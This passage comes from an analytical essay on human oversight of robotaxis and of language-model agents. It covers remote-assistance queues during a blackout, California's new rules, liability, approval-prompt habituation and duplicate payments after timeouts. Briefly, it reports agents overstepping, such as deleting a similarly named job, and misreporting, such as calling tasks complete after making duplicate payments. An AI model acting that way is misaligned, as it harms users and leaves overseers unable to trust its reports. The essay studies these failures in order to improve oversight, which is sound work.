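Waymo treats its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but these two figures imply about 43 vehicles per agent if the whole fleet is on the road. If each request takes 30 seconds, an agent could handle that many vehicles as long as each drove for 21 minutes between requests. The ratio is therefore not alarming in itself, but it becomes inadequate when a shared cause shortens the time between requests.

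### A surge in numbers

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are driving through a blackout, each needs an agent after every three minutes of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one agent can handle, is then (3 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 7. If all 70 agents are available, they can handle 490 vehicles, about half of those affected.

The agents can answer at most 140 requests a minute, so they need about 7.1 minutes (1,000 ÷ 140) to serve all 1,000 vehicles once. Each vehicle spends three of those minutes driving and half a minute with an agent, which leaves about 3.6 minutes of waiting. At any moment, about 420 vehicles are driving, 70 are with an agent, and 510 are stopped in the queue.

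The wait grows quickly once the agents reach their limit. There is no queue with 490 evenly spaced vehicles, but each vehicle waits about 47 seconds with 600 and 2.2 minutes with 800. A fleet could therefore cope with an outage for hours and then fail within a short time, as Waymo's did at about 5 pm.

The example assumes more staff than would be available, because agents also help vehicles in other cities and not every agent is certified for every type of request. If only 35 agents were free for San Francisco, the wait would rise to almost 11 minutes. Vehicles waiting for help also cause traffic jams, which lead to more requests.

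In other respects the example is far too pessimistic. Its vehicles would make about 140 long stops a minute and reach Waymo's total of 1,593 in a little over 11 minutes, whereas the real fleet took 11 hours. Most of Waymo's cars must have requested help much less often than every three minutes, or received an answer in under two minutes. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell which.

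### What a queue does to the agents' work

The calculation assumes that answers are equally good however busy the agents are. According to Waymo's letter, an agent who finishes a request returns to a general pool and takes the next one from any vehicle. Consecutive requests may therefore come from different streets or cities, and the agent has to make sense of a new scene each time. That could take up much of a 30-second answer, judging by the times Lu and colleagues measured for understanding traffic on video. Switching may also make agents slower and less attentive. Combining monitoring with remote driving had that effect in the workstation experiment, although Waymo's agents don't drive.

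A queue also gives agents a strong reason to hurry. In the example, cutting the time per answer from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the wait from 3.6 minutes to about 20 seconds, while taking 45 seconds would increase it to seven minutes. An agent who looks twice may prevent a crash at one intersection but makes hundreds of other cars wait longer. Waymo withdraws agents' certification immediately after a mistake, which gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not disclose whether agents make more mistakes when the queue is long.

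Fatigue adds to the problem, and companies manage it differently. Aurora assigns its specialists to 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires ten minutes of rest for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time. That rule is sensible, but in the example each agent who logs out reduces capacity by two answers a minute, so a company that relies on the rule needs spare staff.

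During a blackout, agents may also start approving requests out of habit. For nearly every request at a dark signal, the correct answer is that the car may treat the intersection as a four-way stop. An agent who spends 30 seconds on each request could give this answer 120 times an hour. If one request in 500 needed a different answer, perhaps because a police officer was directing traffic, the agent would see such a case about once every four hours, after hundreds of routine approvals.

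None of the seven companies told Senator Markey what proportion of remote sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. A very low proportion could mean that the cars' plans are good or that agents have stopped checking them. Having agents practice on recorded stalls could show which, if the recordings include some where the agent should reject the car's plan.

### Remedies and their risks

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert that detects a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out for the cars there, so that they send fewer requests. SFCTA reports that the company also gave its hotline staff more training and created a triage system, but would not tell the city's supervisors when it would have more capacity.

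The table applies five remedies separately to the example with 1,000 vehicles. Real waits would be longer because requests don't arrive evenly.

| Change to the example | Wait for an agent | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 min | – |
| Twice as many agents | About 4 s | Reserve staff lack practice |
| Priority for the 100 most dangerous stalls | Almost none for these; 4.6 min for the others | A stall ranked as harmless becomes dangerous |
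| Half as many questions | About 39 s | A car drives on when it should have asked |
| One answer for every two vehicles | About 4 s | A wrong answer misleads both vehicles |
| Half the vehicles withdrawn | About 4 s | Stranded passengers and badly parked cars |

Doubling the number of agents would nearly eliminate the queue in the example, but most of the extra agents would have little to do on ordinary days. People called in from other jobs would be out of practice and would face unusual scenes. Zoox tracks how busy its tacticians are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road. These measures are safer if taken before a queue forms.

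Extra remote agents can't retrieve a car that won't move. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals on the day of the power cut. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that a Waymo incident in the city takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve. Her estimate appears in GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article that retells a Fast Company investigation. If one field crew needed that long for each car, it would take 21 hours to retrieve 63 cars.

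The Voice of San Francisco reports that someone at a city hearing raised the idea of Waymo using workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. These workers might arrive sooner than Waymo's own crews, but they would be working in live traffic around a vehicle they hardly knew.

Handling the most dangerous stalls first changes which vehicles wait, but it doesn't shorten the queue. In the example, serving 100 vehicles first delays each of the others by only about a minute, which is worthwhile if one of the 100 is blocking an ambulance. Choosing them is difficult because a harmless stall can become dangerous when an ambulance turns into the street. The ranking therefore has to change while cars wait, and a dispatcher's call about a car should move it to the front.

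An operator may have to free a less urgent car before the most dangerous one because the first is blocking the second. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Software that treats each request separately can't work out this order.

Removing the confirmation step is the most direct response to the power cut, but it also removes a check that may have prevented some mistakes. The longer the wait for an answer, the more the check must lower the chance of an error to be worthwhile. In the earlier live-lane example, each minute of standing still had to lower that chance by one percentage point to justify its risk. At that rate, the check needs to lower it by only about 0.17 percentage points if an agent answers within ten seconds, but by more than four with the 3.6-minute queue and the 30-second answer.

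Asking the operator the same question can therefore be a good precaution at noon and a hazard at six in the evening. A car should consider the expected wait when deciding whether to ask and, above all, where to wait. If it can recognize the dark signal well before the intersection and expects a long queue for the operator, it could pull over before the intersection instead of stopping at it. A car that still can't interpret the intersection should stay out of it, however long the queue is.

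An agent who confirms that a signal is dark could answer for every car that approaches it over the next few minutes. Marking a whole region as blacked out extends the same idea. But if a shared answer is wrong, it misleads every car that relies on it. Suppose an answer is wrong 2% of the time and 50 cars need it. If agents answer each car independently, they will mislead one car on average, with a 64% chance of misleading at least one. A single shared answer also misleads one car on average, but it has a 98% chance of misleading none and a 2% chance of misleading all 50.

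An answer shared among many cars needs stricter limits than an answer to one car, because fifty cars making the same mistake could block a district. Cars should share only the fact that the signal is dark, and each should still check for cross traffic, pedestrians and police officers. The answer should expire after a few minutes, or immediately if any car detects a working light, because power may return to one intersection before the next.

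**Withdrawal of the fleet.** In the example, taking half the vehicles off the road helps as much as doubling the staff, and it doesn't require anyone to answer faster. But suspending a service doesn't immediately clear the streets. The city received most of its incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars returning to a depot may also have to pass through the same dark intersections. Waymo first told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. Some of its facilities had also lost power.

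Waymo told the supervisors that it didn't cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. It also said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Concern for riders is a fair reason to finish trips already under way, but not to accept new ones. A passenger in a stopped Waymo may get out, although the company advises staying seated with the belt fastened. The CPUC, the state regulator, later asked Waymo for more information, and in May 2026 the company submitted its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

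A company that withdraws its cars early loses fares and leaves people without transport, sometimes for an outage that would have ended within minutes, but withdrawing them late leaves cars standing in the road. Companies can limit both problems by acting in stages. They could stop accepting trips into the affected area as soon as waits lengthen, then start parking empty cars if waits keep growing. Waymo can use its new alert to do this, but it still has to decide in advance how long a wait it will tolerate.

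## Software agents that stop and wait for a person

A software agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's billing system. A stopped agent doesn't block a street as a stopped robotaxi can, so waiting for a person usually does far less harm. But the agent may have left a job half done, and a person who doesn't know which steps it has finished can cause harm by repeating or reversing one.

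### Why agents stop

OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists the usual reasons a browser agent stops or pauses. The agent pauses when it needs more information, or before an action that is hard to undo or commits the user to something. It stops when a website requires signing in or paying, which it cannot do, and it may stop at a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, had a takeover mode. When a task required a login, the agent paused and prompted the user to take control of its browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control, which protected passwords but also kept the agent from seeing what the user did. A user who signed in and then pressed "confirm order" could return control with the agent's next step already complete. Similarly, a remote driver may hand back a car whose software did not track the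 drive. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, stops for a wider range of reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model, Claude, to classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The table shows the most common reasons.

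| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
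| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent can also fail to stop when it should. Like a robotaxi, it doesn't ask for help when it is confident in a wrong guess. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

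### Why a pause is not a clean stop

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context (the instructions and results it works from) and the changes it has made in the outside world. The system can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but the agent may be able to undo its outside changes only in part. Anyone can see where a stopped car is, but an agent's changes may be spread over several services, and the page where it stopped shows only one of them.

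A request can also take effect after the agent has paused. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes three possible cases when a service doesn't answer in time: the request never ran, it worked but the reply was lost, or the service is still processing it. The agent receives the same timeout message in all three cases.

### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $4,800 and then mark it as paid in the company's accounts. It sends the payment at 10:02 and gets no response. Its login to the accounts has expired, so it stops and asks an employee to sign in. The employee does so at 10:05 and sees the invoice listed as unpaid. The listing doesn't show whether the payment went through, because the agent hadn't yet updated the accounts.

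| What happened to the payment | Bank's list at 10:05 | Employee pays again | Employee marks it as paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank never carried it out | Empty | Supplier gets one payment | Supplier gets nothing |
| It went through, but the reply got lost | Shows the payment | Supplier gets two payments | Correct |
| The bank is still processing it | Empty | Supplier gets two payments | Correct once the payment arrives |

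Checking the bank's list helps only if the payment is on it. Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an agent will both finish such a task and avoid duplicates, unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. In one of Li's simulated faults, delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. With these delays, about 71% of late payments would still be missing from the list at 10:05, and about 13% would still be missing an hour after the agent sent them.

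Reversing a step can do as much harm. If the payment did go through, the employee may find it on the bank's list, see no matching entry in the accounts, assume it was a mistake and recall it. The agent then resumes, relies on its earlier check that the payment went through, and marks the invoice as paid, so the accounts don't show that the supplier is still owed the money.

The best protection against paying twice is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the bank accepts these keys, the agent can safely resend the payment with the same key. An employee who takes over and pays through the bank's website sends a new request without that key, so the bank may not recognize it as a repeat and may pay twice.

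Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services. Leading models told to do everything exactly once produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in progress. Making keys available for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person taking over can't rely on its summary alone.

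The agents in these tests could also call on a simulated operator, who saw what had happened to every failed request. A real employee often starts with the same empty list as the agent, and needs a record of what happened to each failed request to resume safely.

| Entry | In this case | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | One payment of $4,800 for this invoice | Paying the wrong amount or supplier |
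| Steps with a confirmed result | None | Trusting a step that only seemed to work |
| Steps with an unknown result | Payment sent at 10:02, no answer | Treating "no answer" as "not sent" |
| Key | The label sent with the payment | Resending under a new label |
| Last check | Bank's list empty at 10:05 | Relying on an old check |
| Steps not started | Updating the accounts | Reading "unpaid" as evidence |
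| Next step | Resend with the same key, or wait and ask the bank | Paying again by hand |

An invoice is rarely due within the hour, so waiting does almost no harm, while paying twice could cost $4,800. The employee should add anything they do themselves to the record before the agent resumes.

### How often people step in

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on real use, but they are self-reported. Claude classified the sessions, and the company could not inspect them by hand for privacy reasons. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

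Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent run without approving its actions. They did this in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In Koopman's terms, these users have gone from deciders to supervisors, and supervision works only if they are watching.

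Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, which the company treats as an upper bound, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls would take one or two irreversible actions.

When Claude Code requests permission for an action, users nearly always grant it. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

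### Two readings of a high approval rate

Users may approve so many requests because repeated prompts have taught them to click without reading, an effect called habituation, or because most requests are harmless. The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and one who missed nearly all the harmful ones would approve almost 100%.

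Anthropic tested manual approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the strongest evidence for habituation, but the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

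Independent studies show a similar but weaker pattern. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 21% reported approving them by default and 34% reported becoming less careful over time.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while comments per review fell by 22%. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and approving more and commenting less would be reasonable if the agents had improved.

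Other results show that people still distinguish between requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although some may just want a different plan. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Among the 34 who reviewed each action individually, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about their trip. Eighteen prompts may be too few for people to become habituated.

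Both readings are probably right, since people learn to stop checking requests after a long run of harmless ones. The following data would show how much each contributes.

| What to measure | If habituation dominates | If requests are mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of harmful test requests, inserted at random times | Falls as prompts accumulate | Stays high |
| Time spent on risky requests | Shrinks towards the time for routine ones | Stays longer |
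| Independent review of approved actions | Finds many that the user would have refused | Finds very few |
| Approvals after the agent's work gets worse | Stay high | Fall |

### Asking less and showing more

Anthropic lets an automated check approve routine actions in Claude Code. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, but 11% got through, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so the person may have to step in at an especially confusing point. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

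Rules that users set in advance also reduce the number of prompts, but they did not improve protection in Yan's study. Participants who wrote such rules received 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

The timing of an agent's questions matters as well as their number. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that agents usually pause because they cannot continue, not to confirm that their work so far is correct. If an agent makes a mistake at step 6 of 30, a check at the end may mean redoing 25 steps, while a check at step 10 means redoing five. In a test with 48 people, the researchers used a model of how long errors take to fix to schedule checks along the way. Tasks took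 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues scheduled checks to save time, but a payment needs a check before the agent sends it, even if that slows the work.

A good question also tells the person what will happen if they approve. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will send, where and why, and asks again even if the user has already approved the task. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a fuller preview. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file built from the raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer needs to know where the contents came from.

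In a study of four ways to present approval requests, 80 people made 960 decisions. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 33% with a full chronological log, and 24% with a display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. The linked display's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the plausible range includes no difference. People also took about twice as long with the linked display as with the conventional prompt, 33 seconds against 16. Half the requests were unsafe, so the study doesn't show whether people would still read the display after hundreds of harmless requests.

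Reversible steps make a wrong approval less harmful, but an undo button may not fully restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to put it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Refunding a payment or sending a correction only compensates for the mistake. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy erased changes that someone else had made after the agent acted. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

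A person about to undo an agent's work needs to see what else would be lost. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a dialog that previews which steps the system can and cannot restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback, and fewer still could undo effects on outside services.

When actions can't be undone, a log of completed actions at least prevents users from repeating them. OpenAI warns that its browser agent's final screenshot can be blank even when the task has succeeded, and tells users to check the source before retrying. If the agent was submitting a form, a user who sees a blank screenshot may submit it again. A log entry with the time of submission and the website's confirmation number would show that the form had already been submitted.

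## Qualifications, disclosure and responsibility

Companies that make software agents can largely decide who approves an action and what is logged, but robotaxi companies in California have less freedom. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on who may assist a driverless car remotely, how quickly staff must answer the emergency services, and which stalls a company must report. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls them the DMV's most significant update since it first permitted driverless vehicles in 2018.

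### Remote drivers and remote assistants in California

The last draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* before adoption lists the qualifications, and the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial services too. Like J3016, the rules distinguish people who drive from people who advise.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
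|---|---|---|
| Individual state permit | Yes | No |
| Driver's licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injury or death, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training | Company certifies the person for each driving task | Company certifies the person for each type of request |
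| Working hours | Legal limits for heavy trucks only | No specific limit |

The California DMV first proposed a permit for assistants as well. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped the idea after commenters argued that assistants do not perform the driving task. It added that individual permits would burden companies whose assistants frequently join or leave.

Dropping the permit probably reduced safety only slightly, because its purpose was to let the state check driving records. A clean record wouldn't show whether someone can read a school bus's signals on video. A bigger weakness is that companies train, assess and certify their own staff without a common state test.

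Companies must also describe how they decide how many assistants to have available. The draft sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum wait for a car that requests help, so a company could describe a staffing plan that works on an ordinary day but fails in a power cut.

During a traffic stop or inspection, remote staff may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. This rule addresses a danger in handovers, but it protects an officer leaning into the car only if the remote person knows about the stop and follows the rule. Blocking remote commands at the vehicle itself gives stronger protection.

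### Thirty seconds, two minutes and an override

Further duties apply to driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that these emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

Companies must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. Dispatchers made only 31 calls to Waymo during San Francisco's power cut, so a few people with no other duties could probably have answered them promptly.

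The rule sets no deadline for moving the car once the phone is answered, but it does require the person who answers to have situational awareness of the vehicle. Operators in field trials needed about half a minute to gain that awareness, even when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, so staff will need a system that finds the right car and displays its surroundings as soon as the call comes in.

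Officials can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that any car already inside must exit. The regulation requires the company to instruct its cars within two minutes, but does not require the area to be clear by then. A car stuck in traffic or waiting for an agent may be unable to leave.

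The message helps only if officials send it early. In the Austin shooting, a Waymo blocked Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call. Under a rule like California's, officials would have had to send the message within about six minutes of that call to be sure the company had instructed its cars by then. They would also have needed to set up the channel beforehand, since a company has 30 business days to give an agency what it needs to start sending messages.

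The announcement also lists access to manual override systems as a requirement, but the California DMV applies this only to vehicles that have such a system. Police and firefighters must be able to use the system to immobilise or move the vehicle, and the company must train them. According to the California DMV statement of reasons, commenters doubted that makers of purpose-built vehicles could let an official move the vehicles. If a car has no manual controls, an officer cannot drive it away as the officer in Austin did, and has to rely on remote staff or a tow truck.

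### How the state can enforce the rules

In September 2025, police in San Bruno could not issue a ticket for an illegal U-turn because the car had no human driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that the notice carries no specified penalty.

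The DMV's new power to restrict a service will probably matter more. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs and when and where they operate, or require a person on board. It could, for example, limit a fleet to the number of cars that the company's agents can handle in a blackout.

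These rules may change. The law firm Covington reports that the California Teamsters, a trade union, have vowed legal action, and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the rules. Covington also notes that requirements such as the voice link may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design.

### Rules outside California

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its report in spring 2026. NHTSA collects crash reports and oversees recalls. California's 30-second rule doesn't cover emergency crews in other states.

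| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Technical supervisor for driverless vehicles | In force since 2021 |
| Germany | Remote-driving regulation | In force since December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| United Nations | Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |

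The UK Act makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. BSI Flex 1887, a British guide to the human factors of remote operation, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

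Germany regulates the intervention itself more closely than California does, notably by requiring the technical supervisor to find out why a vehicle stopped before it moves again. That requirement would suit a spacecraft, or a car that has just hit something, but it seems excessive for a car that has paused behind a delivery van, unless a quick look is enough to meet it.

The UN regulation concerns a driver in the seat. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop on its own. Distracted drivers in the simulator study by Kuehn and colleagues often took more than ten seconds to glance at a mirror, so a driver could take over in time to satisfy the regulation without having checked the traffic. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, based on a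 documented safety case.

### What a driving licence shows

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, where Waymo requires a local driving licence but not a US one. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no other company in its investigation has a similar policy. The practice is legal in California, where the DMV told the Assembly Transportation Committee that a foreign licence counts as valid.

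Senator Markey's office argues that anyone who influences a car on US roads should have passed a US test, because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo responds that its agents only advise, that it certifies them for each type of request, and that the car can reject their suggestions. That response does not cover an agent who misunderstands a local rule when answering a factual question.

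The best-documented wrong answer came from an agent working in Michigan, who misjudged the school bus in Austin, so it doesn't support the case against overseas staff. The senator's office asks whether that agent held a US licence, but even the test for a Michigan licence wouldn't have covered Texas law.

| What the work demands | Does a driving test cover it? |
|---|---|
| Knowing the traffic rules | Yes, for the place that issued the licence |
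| Controlling a car from the driver's seat | Yes |
| Understanding a scene on a screen after joining late | No |
| Steering with a delay and no feel for the car | No |
| Answering "I can't tell" when cars are queueing | No |

A driving licence is relevant to remote driving, but it isn't enough. Vay's remote drivers all held one, and safety drivers still had to correct them regularly.

A licence requirement can also exclude people who would advise well, since someone who can't work a brake pedal may still be able to recognize a red light. Motional employs a limited number of assistants who cannot get a US licence because of a physical disability.

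A better test for assistants would use recorded scenes from the places where they will work, but it would have to be long. If an assistant makes no mistakes in 300 scenes, the examiner can be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate on such scenes is below about 1%. With no mistakes in 30 scenes, the examiner can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 10%.

Overseas work raises other issues that neither test would settle. Senator Markey's office warns that foreign operations may fall under foreign laws instead of US rules on cybersecurity and data protection. That risk would remain even if every Waymo agent in the Philippines held a US licence.

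### Who may have to answer for the harm

If a car had hit a child after a wrong answer like the one in Austin, several parties might share responsibility. Legal systems differ in the details, but the main questions are similar.

**The operator** may be at fault if a reasonably careful person with the same information would have answered differently. Koopman's view that whoever makes a decision owes due care supports this. A remote driver has a wider duty because they also control speed and steering.

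An employer is generally responsible for its employees' careless work and for its own failures, such as poor training or too few staff. Contractors can complicate this. The California DMV draft allows remote staff to be employees, contractors or other people the manufacturer designates, so two companies might dispute which of them supervised a remote worker.

**The developer** may be liable for a defective design. In the Austin case, a claimant could point to a prompt that combined two questions and to software that let one "No" outweigh the system's uncertainty. In a robotaxi fleet, the developer and employer are often the same company, but one company may sell the software while another runs the service.

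The person who takes over at the scene may be a police officer, a field worker or a passenger. An officer who drives a stalled car into a pedestrian has made their own decision, but the company might still share the blame if the car moved unexpectedly or its instructions were wrong.

California requires companies to show that they can pay judgments for injury, death or property damage from collisions their vehicles cause. They can do so with insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. The requirement helps ensure that money is available but doesn't determine who was at fault. It also may not cover harm that occurs without a collision, such as when a vehicle delays an ambulance.

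Under a 2018 UK law, the insurer generally pays people injured by an insured vehicle that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to find out whether the software or the remote agent was at fault before being compensated.

### Blaming the last human

The person who acted last is the easiest to blame because their mistake comes right before the harm and is simple to describe. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

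The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Predator crash near Nogales was mainly the pilot's failure to use the checklist. But replacing him would have left the next pilot with the same misleading lever.

Criminal law can make the imbalance worse. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers contributed to the crash. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

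Individual duties still matter. The Predator pilot very likely had time to use his checklist, and the Tempe driver's job was to watch the road. An agent who approves requests without looking at the screen has done something wrong, even if the job is tedious. If nobody answered for such failures, careful colleagues would have to make up for careless ones, and passengers would lose a safeguard.

Punishing every mistake encourages people to hide errors that could end their careers. Waymo's practice of withdrawing an agent's certification after a mistake may protect the next passenger, but it also gives agents a reason not to report a wrong answer that nobody else noticed. A company that wants to learn about such mistakes should treat an honest report more leniently than a concealed error.

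Safety specialists use a *substitution test* to help separate personal failures from design faults. They ask whether another trained person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake. Robotaxi companies can run this test as an experiment because they have recordings. Waymo could show the Austin scene to 50 agents who don't know the outcome, with the same prompt and time limit. If 20 of them also answered "No", the main problem would be the picture or the prompt. If only one did, it would be worth looking more closely at the original agent's attention.

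Even if the result went against the agent, it wouldn't clear the company. People occasionally make mistakes in any repetitive job, so a developer has to expect them. The agent can be at fault for answering carelessly, and the developer can also be at fault for building a car that would pass a school bus after a single careless answer.

### What the companies don't disclose

Accidents alone don't provide enough information to judge any of this fairly. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote staff intervene. His office argues that the public needs these figures to judge how autonomous the cars are.

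A reasonable objection to publishing a single total of remote interventions is that it would make a car that often requests advice as a precaution look worse than one that drives on when it should have asked. California used to require reports of every "disengagement", meaning any time a test vehicle left autonomous mode for safety reasons, and these had the same fault. The California DMV statement says the department ended them because they also counted routine and precautionary cases and gave little insight into safety.

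This is a reason to publish detailed figures, not to withhold them. California's new quarterly reports on "vehicle immobilizations" are a start. The California Assembly Transportation Committee summarizes the term as covering a car that has stopped in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. Each report gives the speed limit, how many minutes the car stood there, what staff tried first, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on rail tracks.

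The definition leaves out the most common kind of intervention. If a remote assistant answers a question and the car drives on by itself, the company has nothing to report, even if the car blocked a lane for ten minutes. Of the 1,593 long Waymo stops during San Francisco's power cut, at most about 64 would count under this definition.

| Data needed | What they would show | Coverage in California's reports |
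|---|---|---|
| Interventions by type, with mileage | How often people advise, drive remotely or take over on the spot | Only stalls that end in retrieval or human driving |
| Wrong answers and driving errors, including harmless ones | The chance that an intervention goes wrong | Not covered |
| Near misses | Dangerous errors that luck kept from becoming crashes | Hard braking, for test permits only |
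| Waiting times | How long a stalled car stays exposed | Minutes stopped, for reported immobilisations |
| Outcomes of comparable stalls left alone | Whether the intervention was better than waiting | Not covered |

Hard braking is a poor measure of near misses during a rescue. California counts a hard-braking event only if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, in autonomous mode. A car creeping at 2 mph is moving at less than one metre per second, so it could stop centimetres from a pedestrian without triggering a report. Companies would need a separate measure for slow movements, such as the smallest distance to a person or object.

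### Comparing interventions with stalls left alone

Even complete records could mislead, because staff are more likely to intervene in dangerous places. The table uses invented figures for 20,000 stalls.

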